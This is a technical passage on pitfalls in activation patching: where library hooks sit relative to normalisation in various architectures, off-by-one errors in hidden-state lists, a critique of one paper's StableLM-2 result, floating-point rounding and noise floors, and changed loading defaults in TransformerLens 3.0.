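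The gap is larger for steering. Adding (10, 0, −10, 0) to the same stream before normalisation gives about (1.39, 0.23, −1.39, −0.23), and scaling the vector up cannot raise the first entry above about 1.41. Adding the same vector after normalisation gives (11, 1, −11, −1), which is far outside the attention layer's normal range of inputs.

Hook names are little help in telling where a hook sits. In TransformerLens, `hook_attn_in` is the residual stream before normalisation. In nnterp, `attentions_input` is the input to the attention module, which in StableLM and LLaMA has already passed through `input_layernorm`. TransformerLens's `hook_mlp_in` and nnterp's `mlps_input` differ in the same way. Adding a steering vector at "the attention input" is therefore a different experiment in each library.

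`hook_mlp_in` is also off by default. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the user has to turn it on with `set_use_hook_mlp_in()`.

### Models that normalise in other places

Gemma 2 has four normalisation layers per block instead of two. A copy of its code on Hugging Face names them `input_layernorm`, `post_attention_layernorm`, `pre_feedforward_layernorm` and `post_feedforward_layernorm`. The block normalises the residual stream, runs attention, and normalises the attention output before adding it to the stream. MaxText, Google's library for training language models, implements the same order.

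Gemma 2 applies an extra normalisation to the output of attention, so "attention output" can mean the vector before or after this step. A HuggingFace hook on `self_attn` or `o_proj` gets the vector before normalisation. HookedTransformer places `hook_attn_out` after normalisation, so the hook captures what attention adds to the residual stream. Users can check which vector a library provides, because only the normalised one equals `hook_resid_mid` minus `hook_resid_pre`.

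Copying the whole vector from another run gives the same result whether the hook is before or after the extra normalisation. So does setting the vector to zero, since RMSNorm maps zero to zero. Other interventions give different results at the two places. For example, doubling the attention output before the normalisation changes nothing except through the tiny constant in the square root, while doubling it afterwards doubles the layer's contribution.

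Gemma 2's extra RMSNorm step also makes each head's contribution depend on the other heads in its layer. Suppose two heads in a layer write (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the gain is 1. RMSNorm turns their sum, (3, 4), into about (0.85, 1.13). Ablating the first head leaves (0, 4), which becomes about (0, 1.41), so the second head's contribution rises from 1.13 to 1.41. In GPT-2 it would stay at 4. An ablation ranking of Gemma 2's heads therefore includes each head's effect on the others in its layer, which occurs before any later component runs.

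The module name `post_attention_layernorm` can also mislead, because it refers to different layers in different models. In LLaMA and StableLM, it is the normalisation before the MLP, and its input is the residual stream after attention. In Gemma 2, its input is the raw attention output, and the normalisation before the MLP is called `pre_feedforward_layernorm`. A script that patches LLaMA's residual stream through the input of `post_attention_layernorm` will also run on Gemma 2, but there it overwrites the attention output instead of the residual stream.

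In OLMo 2, which normalises only outputs, the attention module reads the residual stream directly. BERT, an older model from Google, normalises the stream itself after each addition:

$$h = \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{attn}(x)), \qquad x_\text{next} = \text{LayerNorm}(h + \text{MLP}(h)).$$

Each block in BERT rescales everything that earlier blocks wrote to the residual stream, so the stream is not a running sum. Copying the whole stream at one position still works as usual, but the size of one component's contribution does not stay fixed in later blocks.

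According to the TransformerLens documentation, `hook_attn_in`, `hook_mlp_in` and the separate inputs for queries, keys and values hold the residual stream before normalisation in most architectures, but for OLMo 2 and BERT-style models they "read the post-attention residual instead". This is reasonable for `hook_mlp_in`, because the MLP comes after attention, but odd for `hook_attn_in`. Taken literally, it means `hook_attn_in` would hold a vector that exists only after the attention layer has run, so a patch there would come too late to change that layer's attention. The documentation does not treat the two hooks separately. A researcher who needs `hook_attn_in` on OLMo 2 should check whether patching it changes the attention weights in the same layer.

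DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models are another exception. Their attention first compresses the information for keys and values into one short vector, then expands it for every head. In other models, TransformerLens provides separate copies of the input for queries, keys and values, so a researcher can test whether an earlier head changes where a later head attends or what it copies. It doesn't provide them for DeepSeek because the compressed vector has no clean split, and patching it changes keys and values at once. Testing them separately is mathematically possible, but the code would have to run the compression twice, on two different inputs.

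The start of the model has similar mismatches. TransformerBridge points `hook_embed` to the plain token embedding in most models, but to the output of a LayerNorm in BERT and Bloom, which normalise their embeddings. In those two models, noise added at `hook_embed` isn't rescaled by that LayerNorm. Bloom's blocks normalise their inputs, as GPT-2's do, so the source comment that calls both BERT and Bloom "post-LN models" is wrong about Bloom.

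`hook_pos_embed` changes meaning more drastically. In GPT-2 it is the position vector that the model adds to the stream, and zeroing it removes that information. In rotary models the name points to the output of the rotary module, which in StableLM consists of tables of cosines and sines. The code computes the rotated part of a query as

$$q_\text{rot} = q \odot \cos + \text{rotate}(q) \odot \sin,$$

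where $\text{rotate}$ swaps the two halves of the vector and flips one sign. Zeroing both tables makes this part of every query and key zero, so it deletes content as well as position. To remove only the position, a researcher would set the cosines to 1 and the sines to 0.

Gemma models multiply the embedding by $\sqrt d$, and whether a hook on the embedding module captures this scaling depends on the version of the code. A copy of the 2024 Gemma 2 code on Hugging Face applies the factor outside the module, so the hook reads the unscaled vector. Newer code applies it inside the module, so the same hook reads the scaled vector. For a stream of 3,072 entries (the example in a code comment), the two readings differ by a factor of about 55.

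### The hidden_states list

Many researchers read activations without hooks by passing `output_hidden_states=True` to a HuggingFace model, which returns a list of residual-stream states. In the Gemma 2 code, the model appends the current stream to this list before each block, so entry 0 is the embedding and entry i is the input of block i. After the last block, HuggingFace's decoder models apply the final normalisation and append the result, so a model with 24 blocks returns 25 entries.

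| Entry (24 blocks) | Content | TransformerLens name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | embedding | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
| 5 | output of block 4, input of block 5 | `blocks.4.hook_resid_post`, `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` |
| 23 | output of block 22, input of block 23 | `blocks.22.hook_resid_post`, `blocks.23.hook_resid_pre` |
| 24 | output of block 23 after the final normalisation | `ln_final`, after gain and bias |

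The unnormalised output of the last block is missing from the list. "Layer 5" can mean entry 5 or entry 6, depending on whether the author counts the embedding.

A toy model shows what a slip of one entry does to a patch. Its stream is a single number, 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and each of three blocks multiplies it by 1.5. There is no normalisation. The outputs are 3.375 and −3.375. If the researcher patches entry i into the input of block i, the output is 3.375 and recovery is 1. If the source is entry i + 1 by mistake, the state has already been through block i and now goes through it again. The output is 5.06, and recovery is

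$$\frac{5.06 - (-3.375)}{3.375 - (-3.375)} = 1.25$$

at every one of the three blocks.

The normalised last entry causes a different error in the logit lens. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) collects the states this way and applies the final normalisation to every entry except the embedding before projecting each to logits. As described in the February version, this procedure normalises the last entry twice. With a gain of (1, 3, 1, 1), applying LayerNorm once to (2, 2, −2, −2) gives (1, 3, −1, −1). Applying it again gives about (0.30, 4.52, −0.90, −0.90), so the second entry's lead over the first grows from 2 to 4.2. The error affects only the last point of the curve, which is the only one that should match the model's real output.

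### The StableLM-2 case

Marín's paper, revised in July 2026, also contains a patching experiment whose result seemed impossible to Marín. The study examines how models process right and wrong answers. It uses 300 queries, each in two versions that differ only in the final answer. For example, "In the US, an ambulance responds to a medical emergency. Dial:" is followed by "911" in the correct run and "999" in the incorrect one. For three models, Marín replaced the residual-stream input of one layer in the incorrect run with the state from the correct run, then measured how much the correct token's logit recovered.

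| Model | Middle layers | Late layers | Control queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 | −0.03 ± 1.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 | 0.07 ± 1.00 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 | 1.38 ± 0.74 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across queries. Control queries need less specialised knowledge. StableLM-2 recovered the answer at every layer, including the first.

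Marín rejects the StableLM-2 row as an artefact, arguing that patching the first layer's input can't recover the answer and that recovery can't legitimately exceed 1. The paper traces the fault to the location of StableLM-2's blocks, which it places at `transformer.h`. The positions in the collected list supposedly did not match the layers being patched there, so every layer received a nearly final state. Marín excludes the model but accepts the LLaMA-2 and Mistral results as a valid null, meaning that single-layer patching did not localise the effect. The paper leaves open whether the mechanism is spread over many components or sits in one place that the method missed.

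`transformer.h` is the wrong location, at least for the official code. In the version that jon-tow uploaded, StableLM-2 keeps its blocks in `model.layers`, as LLaMA does. `transformer.h` is GPT-2's name, and looking it up in this code would raise an error. Marín's script may have failed on StableLM-2 in some other way, but the published explanation doesn't identify how.

The more serious problem is with the expected result. Suppose the two prompts share their first $n$ tokens and differ only in token $n+1$, the answer. These models are causal, meaning that a position can read only itself and earlier positions. The states at positions 1 to $n$ are therefore equal in both runs, at every layer. If a researcher now replaces the state at position $n+1$ before some layer with the state from the correct run, the whole residual stream at that layer equals the correct run's. The remaining layers perform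 the same computation on the same input, so the logits are those of the correct run and

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = 1.$$

This holds for every layer, model and measure with a nonzero gap. It is obvious at the first layer, where replacing the input amounts to typing "911" instead of "999". So correctly patching the answer position, or replacing all positions, would give a recovery near 1 at all layers, which Marín takes as the sign of a broken patch.

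This doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, because its prompts differ in the middle. After the first layer, activations at later positions also differ because they depend on the changed name, so patching one position replaces only part of the difference. The pattern of recoveries across positions then shows where the information is.

How to interpret the table depends on which positions Marín patched, but the paper doesn't specify them. It describes the patch as replacing "the residual-stream input", which could mean every position, but it takes its other measurements at the last token, so the patch may be only there. In either case the result for LLaMA-2 should be 1, but the paper reports about 0.

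A patch with no effect would give zero recovery on every query, which would explain the mean of zero but not the reported standard deviation of close to 1. The patch would have no effect if it went to a query token before the answer, because it would replace a state with an identical one, or if the hook never fired.

The answers may also have been longer than one token. The paper requires single tokens, but the examples in its appendix are whole sentences, including one that begins "Treasury bonds" and another that begins "High-yield bonds". Patching only the last token of such answers would leave differences at earlier tokens in place, so recovery could be low in early layers. It should still approach 1 near the end, where little computation remains that could bring the wrong answer back, but LLaMA-2's late layers average −0.05. If the answers also differed in length, the same position number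 would refer to unrelated words in the two runs.

Some of the spread may come from a small gap between the runs, which makes recovery sensitive to tiny discrepancies. The metric is the logit of "911" as the next token after an answer the model has already read, and this need not differ much between the runs. The paper mentions a rule for clipping extreme values but doesn't state it, so it is unclear how very large ratios affected the averages. However, a small gap can't explain LLaMA-2's mean if the patch really restored the correct run.

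Misaligned source states remain a plausible explanation for part of the StableLM-2 result, namely its departures from 1. An exact replacement would give a recovery of 1 for every query, but the StableLM-2 recoveries have a mean of 1.38 and a standard deviation of 0.74. In the toy model, misaligning the states by one entry gives a uniform recovery above 1 without using any nearly final state. If each block received the last state instead, the toy recoveries would be 2.19, 1.63 and 1.25, which are not uniform. A three-block toy is weak evidence about StableLM-2, but it shows that Marín's explanation involves a larger error than is needed to produce the pattern.

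Marín has since changed the code to capture the source state with the same kind of hook that inserts it, which rules out an error in the list, but had not re-run the experiment for the July version. If the new code patches the answer position, it should return 1 at every layer for StableLM-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. These values would not show where the models process the answer. To show that, the experiment would have to patch something smaller than the stream, such as one attention or MLP output at the answer position, which leaves the wrong token's embedding in place. Until the difference between the models is explained, the 0s for LLaMA-2 are no better evidence than the 1s for StableLM-2.

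Marín reports a second fault, a conflict between the paper's patching hooks and HuggingFace's own collection of hidden states. According to Marín, Transformers has, since version 4.40, installed internal hooks on every layer when a user requests hidden states. Together with the patching hooks, these caused endless recursion or, worse, NaN outputs ("not a number", the value for undefined results) without an error message. Marín now turns off the collection during patched runs and removes each hook even if the run fails.

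The remedy is sensible, but the explanation is incomplete. Gemma 2 was added to the library after version 4.40, and its 2024 code collects the states in an ordinary loop without hooks, so the clash can't affect every model from that version on. PyTorch also runs multiple hooks on a module one after another, and they don't call each other. Recursion would require a hook that runs the model, for instance to fetch the source state. Silent NaNs are dangerous whatever their cause. A test such as `recovery > 1` is false for NaN, so it doesn't flag the problem, and pandas, the usual Python library for tables, leaves NaNs out of its averages by default. The reported mean would therefore exclude the affected prompts without warning.

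## Numerical precision

The derivations so far assumed exact arithmetic, but real models store every number with a limited number of bits and round after each step. Two libraries that evaluate the same formula can round at different points, so a patch that is algebraically identical in both can still give slightly different results. How much this matters depends on the number format and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

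### Three number formats

Most models run in float32, float16 or bfloat16. Each format stores a number as a sign, an exponent $e$ and a mantissa $k$ of $m$ bits, which together represent

$$\pm\left(1 + \frac{k}{2^m}\right)\times 2^e.$$

Neighbouring values between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are therefore $2^{e-m}$ apart, so the gap doubles each time the numbers double in size.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap from 1 to 2 | Gap from 16 to 32 | Gap from 64 to 128 |
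|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000008 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Storing a result rounds it to the nearest value the format can represent, with an error of at most half the gap between neighboring values. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which float32 stores to within 0.00000005 and float16 and bfloat16 both store as 1. Float16 has smaller gaps than bfloat16 but can't store anything above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers the same range as float32.

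### What rounding does to recovery

A model running in bfloat16 stores logits between 16 and 32 as multiples of 0.125, so rounding can change each logit by up to 0.0625. The errors in the logits for the right and wrong answers can add up, which shifts the logit difference by up to 0.125.

| Exact logits | Exact difference | Stored logits | Stored difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.06 and 19.94 | 0.12 | 20 and 20 | 0 |
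| 20.07 and 19.93 | 0.14 | 20.125 and 19.875 | 0.25 |

The numerator of recovery is the patched logit difference minus the corrupted one, and it can be off by up to 0.25. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are only 0.5 apart, recovery can be off by 0.5, so a patch with no effect could appear to restore half the behaviour. If they are 5 apart, the error is at most 0.05.

With a small stored gap of 0.5, every recovery is a multiple of 0.25, so a heat map of the results has only a few distinct shades.

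These are worst cases. If rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over their range, the error in the numerator has a standard deviation of about 0.07, or 0.14 in recovery for a gap of 0.5. Averaging the logit differences over 100 prompts before dividing would reduce the recovery error to 0.014, if the code averages in float32. These estimates include only the rounding of the final logits, and every earlier layer adds its own errors.

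Many scripts convert the logits to float32 before subtracting them. This prevents further rounding in later steps, such as the softmax or an average over prompts, but it doesn't recover the digits lost when the model stored the logits. One way to avoid that loss is to convert the final normalised vector and the unembedding to float32 before multiplying them. Another is to multiply the final normalised vector by the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, which gives the logit difference directly. Bfloat16 values near 0.12 are only 0.0005 apart, so even a 16-bit result would be accurate enough. Neither method undoes the rounding in earlier layers.

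An offset shared by all logits cancels from the logit difference but still reduces precision. Logits of 100 and 97 are in a range where bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart. If centring the unembedding lowers both by 90, they become 10 and 7, where the gaps are 0.063 and 0.031. Centring can therefore make the stored logits more accurate, although rounding the centred weights adds error of its own.

### Rewriting weights at 16 bits

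TransformerLens loads models in float32 by default and suggests a 16-bit format to users who run out of memory. The earlier advice to load 16-bit models without processing applies here, because TransformerLens loads the weights in the chosen format before folding and centring them, and stores the results in that format too.

A gain of 1.5 and a weight of 1.0078125 both fit exactly in bfloat16. Their product, 1.51171875, lies halfway between two bfloat16 values, so storing it in bfloat16 causes an error of 0.0039, or about 0.26%. The product would be exact in float32, because a bfloat16 number has 8 significant bits including the leading 1, the product of two such numbers has at most 16, and float32 holds 24. A researcher can therefore load a bfloat16 checkpoint in float32 and fold the gain into the weights with no rounding error. Only the bias sums and the means that centring subtracts would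 still round, by tiny amounts.

The library logs its advice as a warning only when `fold_ln` is on. A user who works at 16 bits with folding off and centring on gets no warning, even though centring also changes the weights.

Rounding the weights slightly alters the model. The clean, corrupted and patched runs all use the same altered model, so repeating the experiment on it won't reveal the error.

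### The order of addition

Floating-point sums can depend on the order in which the terms are added. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and the next representable number, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds to 1, and it rounds to 1 again after adding 0.0027. Float32 gives the same total in both orders for these numbers, but the order still changes its sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

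Reading each head's output separately can change the order of operations. HuggingFace's output projection combines all heads in one matrix multiplication, which on a GPU usually keeps its running total in float32 and rounds once at the end. To return each head's output, TransformerLens has to compute the outputs separately and then add them. If two heads' outputs are 1.003 and −0.999, bfloat16 rounds them to 1 and −1, which sum to 0, while the single multiplication would give about 0.004. Turning on per-head outputs can therefore change the logits slightly before the researcher has patched anything.

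Libraries may also differ in which steps they perform in float32 while the rest of the model runs at 16 bits. The commit notes in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* describe attention code that raises tensors to float32 for stability while the model's setting stays at float16 or bfloat16. A HuggingFace commit note on the protein model ESMFold2, displayed on the code-comparison site SemanticDiff, describes a "standard Transformers idiom" in which the model runs in the format it was loaded in, with sensitive operations fixed at float32. For ESMFold2, these are LayerNorm and the softmax, while RMSNorm stays in the model's format. Two implementations that nominally run in bfloat16 can therefore round the same attention layer at different steps.

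### Attention kernels

A kernel is a routine that runs on the GPU. Eager attention uses several kernels in a row and stores the full table of attention weights between them. Fused attention uses one kernel, which processes the keys in blocks and never stores the full table. Both methods compute the same formula, but they do the additions in a different order.

A hook on the attention weights needs the eager version of attention, as in StableLM, and Dumas notes that this version is slower. If the baseline run uses fused attention and the patched run uses eager attention, the difference between their results includes the effect of changing kernels as well as the effect of the patch. Running the baseline in eager mode too removes the effect of the kernel change.

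The effect is small in float32. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Scaled_dot_product_attention is not numerically stable*, a user reports that a test comparing a custom transformer with one from timm, a library of image models, began to fail when timm switched to PyTorch's fused routine. The test used NumPy's default relative tolerance of 0.0000001, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring float32 values just above 1, so the test passed only if the outputs were nearly bit-identical. The user proposed 0.000001 instead, which allows a difference of a few gaps.

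### Batches, padding and caches

GPU kernels often split a long sum into pieces and choose the split according to the shape of the input. The same prompt can therefore give different numerical results when it runs alone and when it runs in a batch of 32. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by He and Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as a main reason users of hosted language models see varying outputs. Each kernel returns the same result for the same batch, but the batch changes with the traffic on the server. Custom kernels can make the results identical bit for bit across batch sizes, but they run somewhat slower.

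Patching scripts can easily introduce numerical differences by varying the batch size. A typical script runs the clean prompt once, on its own, then runs the patched prompts in large batches to save time. Using the same batch size for the clean, corrupted and patched runs avoids this mismatch.

Padding also changes the input's shape. When prompts in a batch differ in length, the library fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens. A correct attention mask gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero, so they add nothing to any sum, but the longer input may still cause the kernel to split the sum differently. According to a comment in the TransformerLens code, its text generator always builds a mask so that single prompts and batches follow the same path and give consistent results "regardless of batching". This removes one source of disagreement but doesn't prevent the kernel from splitting the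 sum differently.

During generation, most libraries cache the keys and values of earlier tokens and process only the newest token. Without the cache, the model reprocesses the whole text at each step. The TransformerLens maintainers investigated a case where the two methods chose different tokens in a tiny, randomly initialised version of Bamba, a model that mixes attention with another kind of layer. TransformerLens's output matched the HuggingFace model's bit for bit. But within the HuggingFace model, cached and uncached runs differed by 0.019 at the attention layer, and the two most likely tokens were only 0.0027 apart at the position where the output changed.

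The notes list that check as a float32 run on a CPU and do not explain the 0.019 difference. For values around 1, that is about 160,000 times the gap between adjacent float32 numbers. Rounding alone would rarely produce such a large difference in a tiny model, so the two paths may well perform different calculations.

### When a small error changes a choice

Most of a transformer responds smoothly to small changes, so a small numerical error stays small. But a small error can have a large effect where the model picks the largest of several numbers. For example, if the model generates text by always taking the most likely token, an error that swaps the top two tokens can change the rest of the text.

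Yuan and colleagues show the two most likely tokens swapping places between bfloat16 runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two logits differed by ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125 in the first run, which is the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values for logits between 16 and 32, and were equal in the second. The smallest possible change in one stored logit was therefore enough to remove a lead of almost six percentage points.

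In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can change which experts process a token. A router scores the experts for each token and keeps only the few with the highest scores. Suppose it keeps one, the scores are 1.003 and 1, and the experts would output 5 and −3 respectively. Bfloat16 stores both scores as 1, so the layer may output −3 where float32 would give 5. Keeping two experts doesn't remove the jump, because the second-ranked expert usually has substantial weight when the third overtakes it.

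TransformerLens' *Special Cases* compares the library's version of Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, with the original. In half precision, the absolute difference between their logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is the gap between adjacent float16 values from 2 to 4. The page does not give the prompts or the largest error, and the largest error matters more here than the standard deviation. Numerical differences should rarely change which experts the model selects, but the effects should be large when they do, so a low standard deviation over many logits is compatible with a few badly wrong predictions.

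The maintainers propose two remedies: loading the model without weight processing, and using a more precise format. Going by the code, skipping the processing should do little for Mixtral's routing in HookedTransformer. The library already skips most of it for this kind of model, and the rest is mostly centring the unembedding, which comes after the last router. Higher precision addresses the cause, because smaller errors change the router's choice of experts less often. For a fair comparison, the HuggingFace model has to run at the higher precision too.

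In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can legitimately change which expert the router picks, and that change is part of the patch's effect. A large effect at a single token of a single prompt could come from such a change or from rounding, and repeating the run in float32 would help tell them apart.

### Measurements on generated text

Yuan and colleagues measured how much results change when only the GPUs and batch size vary. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of maths and programming problems, always choosing the most likely next token. They tested each model on each problem set in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning.

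| Format | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| float16 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| float32 | 0 | 0.12 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three of them. Accuracy was much steadier on MATH500, though over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

These figures overstate the problem for activation patching, which usually reads the logits from a single pass through the model, so there is no later text for a changed token to alter. The team's measurements of token probabilities before the answers diverged are more relevant. The probability of the top token varied most across set-ups in bfloat16, clearly less in float16 and hardly at all in float32. It tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also studies token probabilities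 instead of generated text. It cites a large earlier study that attributes differing outputs to rounding and to nondeterministic kernels, especially for fused attention and normalisation.

Running everything in float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to float32 just before using it. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full float32, and at most 3.4% of the answers diverged. It would also suit patching on a large model with raw weights, since the activations would stay in float32. It would not repair folded weights, because the library rounds them when it stores them.

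### Circuit discovery at low precision

In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested patching itself at reduced precision. They used ACDC, an automated method that patches the connections (edges) between components one at a time and discards those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. They scored ACDC by the chance that it ranks an edge from the known circuit above an edge outside that circuit, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the scores below, they measured the change in output by KL divergence. The docstring task is to predict argument names in Python documentation.

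| Precision | Indirect-object task | Docstring task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits throughout | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 8 bits throughout | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PAHQ: tested head at 32 bits, other heads at 8 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

With 8-bit precision throughout, the method did no better than guessing. Wang, Yang and colleagues give two causes. The first is underflow, where an effect becomes zero because it is smaller than the smallest positive number the format can hold. They put that limit at $2^{-6}$, or about 0.016, for their 8-bit format with 3 mantissa bits. The format normally also has a few smaller values, down to about 0.002, but even those are above ACDC's lowest threshold here, 0.001, so the argument still holds.

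The other cause is that small terms get lost in large sums. With 3 mantissa bits, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so a head that adds 0.9 to a residual stream entry of 16 leaves it at 16. Bfloat16 has the same problem on a smaller scale. A head that adds 0.2 to an entry of 100 leaves it at 100.

The team attributes PAHQ's recovery to the precision of the tested head, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because PAHQ, unlike the 8-bit baseline, also keeps everything outside attention in bfloat16 and combines the heads in 32 bits. Another test, on the indirect-object task, suggests that the precision of the other components matters too. PAHQ scored 0.61 with those components at 4 bits, 0.93 at 8 bits and 0.96 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the tested head was still precise, but the later layers could not carry the small difference to the output.

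The 16-bit score is reassuring for GPT-2, but it doesn't cover the most common case, where a researcher loads the entire model in bfloat16, including the tested head. The score also measures only how well a method ranks edges. A method can rank edges almost perfectly and still get individual effects wrong by enough to matter in a table of recoveries.

### Measuring the noise floor

To find how large a patching effect must be to stand out from rounding error, the researcher runs the clean and corrupted prompts several times each without a patch and records how much the logit difference varies. Any variation is numerical, because nothing else changes between runs of the same prompt.

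To measure numerical noise, the runs have to vary whatever varies in the real experiment or between the laboratories being compared, such as the batch size, the padding, the attention kernel or the GPU. Repeating the same command often isn't enough, because many kernels return identical bits for identical input, which would make the noise look like zero. The 12 set-ups of Yuan and colleagues are a good example to follow.

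Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the logit difference across these runs and $G$ the gap between clean and corrupted. If the errors in the clean, corrupted and patched runs are independent, similar in size and small compared with $G$, the standard deviation of a recovery $R$ is about

$$\frac{s}{G}\sqrt{1 + R^2 + (1-R)^2}.$$

The term 1 comes from the patched run, $R^2$ from the clean run, and $(1-R)^2$ from the corrupted run. For recoveries between 0 and 1, the noise is largest at 0 and 1, where it equals $\sqrt2\,s/G$.

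Suppose five set-ups give clean logit differences of 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.75. Then $s$ is 0.088. With a gap of 0.5, a patch with no effect has a recovery of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a measured recovery of 0.1 cannot be distinguished from noise. With a gap of 5, the standard deviation is about 0.025, so a recovery of 0.1 is four standard deviations above 0.

Testing more patches also produces more false positives. In a grid of 204 patches, like the one in the first section, about nine would exceed twice the noise by chance if none had any effect and the errors were independent and normally distributed. The errors are not independent, however, because all 204 patches share one corrupted run, and an error in that run shifts the whole grid in the same direction.

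A noise floor measured this way does not include errors that are the same in every run. One example is the rounding error from folding weights at 16 bits. Another is an error caused by a faulty backend. According to a comment in the TransformerLens code, MPS, PyTorch's interface to Apple GPUs, "may produce silently incorrect results". To find such errors, the researcher has to run the same prompts in float32 on another device, with weights also loaded and processed in float32.

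## Changes in defaults, versions and tokenisation

A patching script usually loads a model and tokenises text before running its analysis. Researchers reuse the analysis code for years while the libraries it depends on change. If an update changes the loaded model or the tokens, the same analysis gives different numbers, often without an error message. These differences can be far larger than rounding error.

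### Five ways to load the same model

On 17 April 2026, TransformerLens 3.0 made weight processing optional, and a researcher can now load GPT-2 in five ways. `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` folds and centres the weights by default, but TransformerBridge keeps the raw weights until the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`.

| Loading call | Weights | Hook names |
|---|---|---|
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` | folded and centred | old |
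| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing` | raw values, copied into the library's own model | old |
| `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` | raw, in the HuggingFace model | new, with old names as aliases |
| The same, then `enable_compatibility_mode()` | folded and centred | new and old |
| The same, then `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` | raw | new and old |

The new names follow one pattern. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`. The TransformerLens migration guide says the old names keep working on a bridge, but the reference page says compatibility mode enables them. Enabling that mode with `no_processing=True` is therefore safer for an old script that needs raw weights.

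Upgrading to version 3 doesn't by itself change the weights, because `from_pretrained` still processes them. The numbers change when the researcher switches to the new loading call. The maintainers intend to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version and may also drop the old hook names then, so old scripts will eventually need either the new call or an older version of the library.

The migration guide says that `run_with_cache` and weights such as `W_V` and `b_V` "work identically" on the bridge. Their names and shapes are the same, but their values differ. In GPT-2, `b_V` is zero after the old default processing and nonzero on a plain bridge. A script that zero-ablates single heads will therefore run on both but produce different effect sizes, while a script that patches whole activations and measures the logit difference is not affected.

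The release announcement lists three steps as the old defaults but omits a fourth, folding value biases. Turning on only the three listed steps restores the old logits but not the old zero-ablation results for heads, which also depend on folding value biases. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` without arguments turns on all four.

### Why the default changed

The main reason for the bridge was that the project had to reimplement and verify each model it added. A funding request on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, sought $10,000 for Bryce Meyer, then the lead maintainer, to spend two months removing the need for this work. According to a later update on Manifund, version 2 supported about 200 models. In the TransformerLens README from June 2026, the count is more than 9,000.

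This explains why the bridge wraps HuggingFace's code, but not why it leaves the weights unprocessed by default, since compatibility mode can process a wrapped model. According to the README, raw weights give logits and activations that match HuggingFace's. They are also the safer default for a library that adds architectures quickly, because each processing step relies on assumptions that someone has to check for every new model.

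The default has stayed the same since. *transformer-lens* (2026), a page on the package tracker DepScope, listed version 3.1.0 by 30 April. In a copy of the code from about September, the TransformerLens README still describes raw weights as the default, and it now gives a total of over 15,000 models. Other details have changed between releases. According to the migration guide, `n_ctx` and `n_devices` are no longer loading options, but the bridge's reference page includes both.

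### When compatibility mode changes the model

Compatibility mode should preserve a model's probabilities, but the TransformerLens commit notes record several models where it did not. The worst was Trinity-Nano-Preview, a 6-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Arcee. Its loss was 2.34 with raw weights and 10.87 in compatibility mode, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 53,000 tokens. The maintainers turned off `fold_ln` for this architecture.

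In their note, they attribute the problem to the extra normalisation that Trinity applies after attention and after the MLP. That can't be the full explanation, because folding a gain into every matrix that multiplies the normalised vector is valid whatever happens to the outputs later. The folding may have missed one of those matrices, possibly the additional gate matrix in Trinity's attention, which a standard folding routine could overlook. Suppose a normalised entry is 1, its gain is 2, and two matrices multiply it by weights of 3 and 5. The outputs should be 6 and 10. If the library folds the gain into the first matrix only and then discards it, the outputs are 6 and 5.

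A small, randomly initialised version of the model had passed the same checks. New models usually start with every gain at 1, and folding a gain of 1 changes nothing, so such a test can't detect this kind of mistake.

Compatibility mode can change a model's outputs even when `no_processing=True` turns off every processing step. It shifted the logits of VaultGemma, a Google model, by 9.6 without changing any weights. The maintainers traced this to how the mode runs the model from its stored weights, and they excluded VaultGemma from that part of their checks. For this model, the third and fifth loading calls in the table give different outputs.

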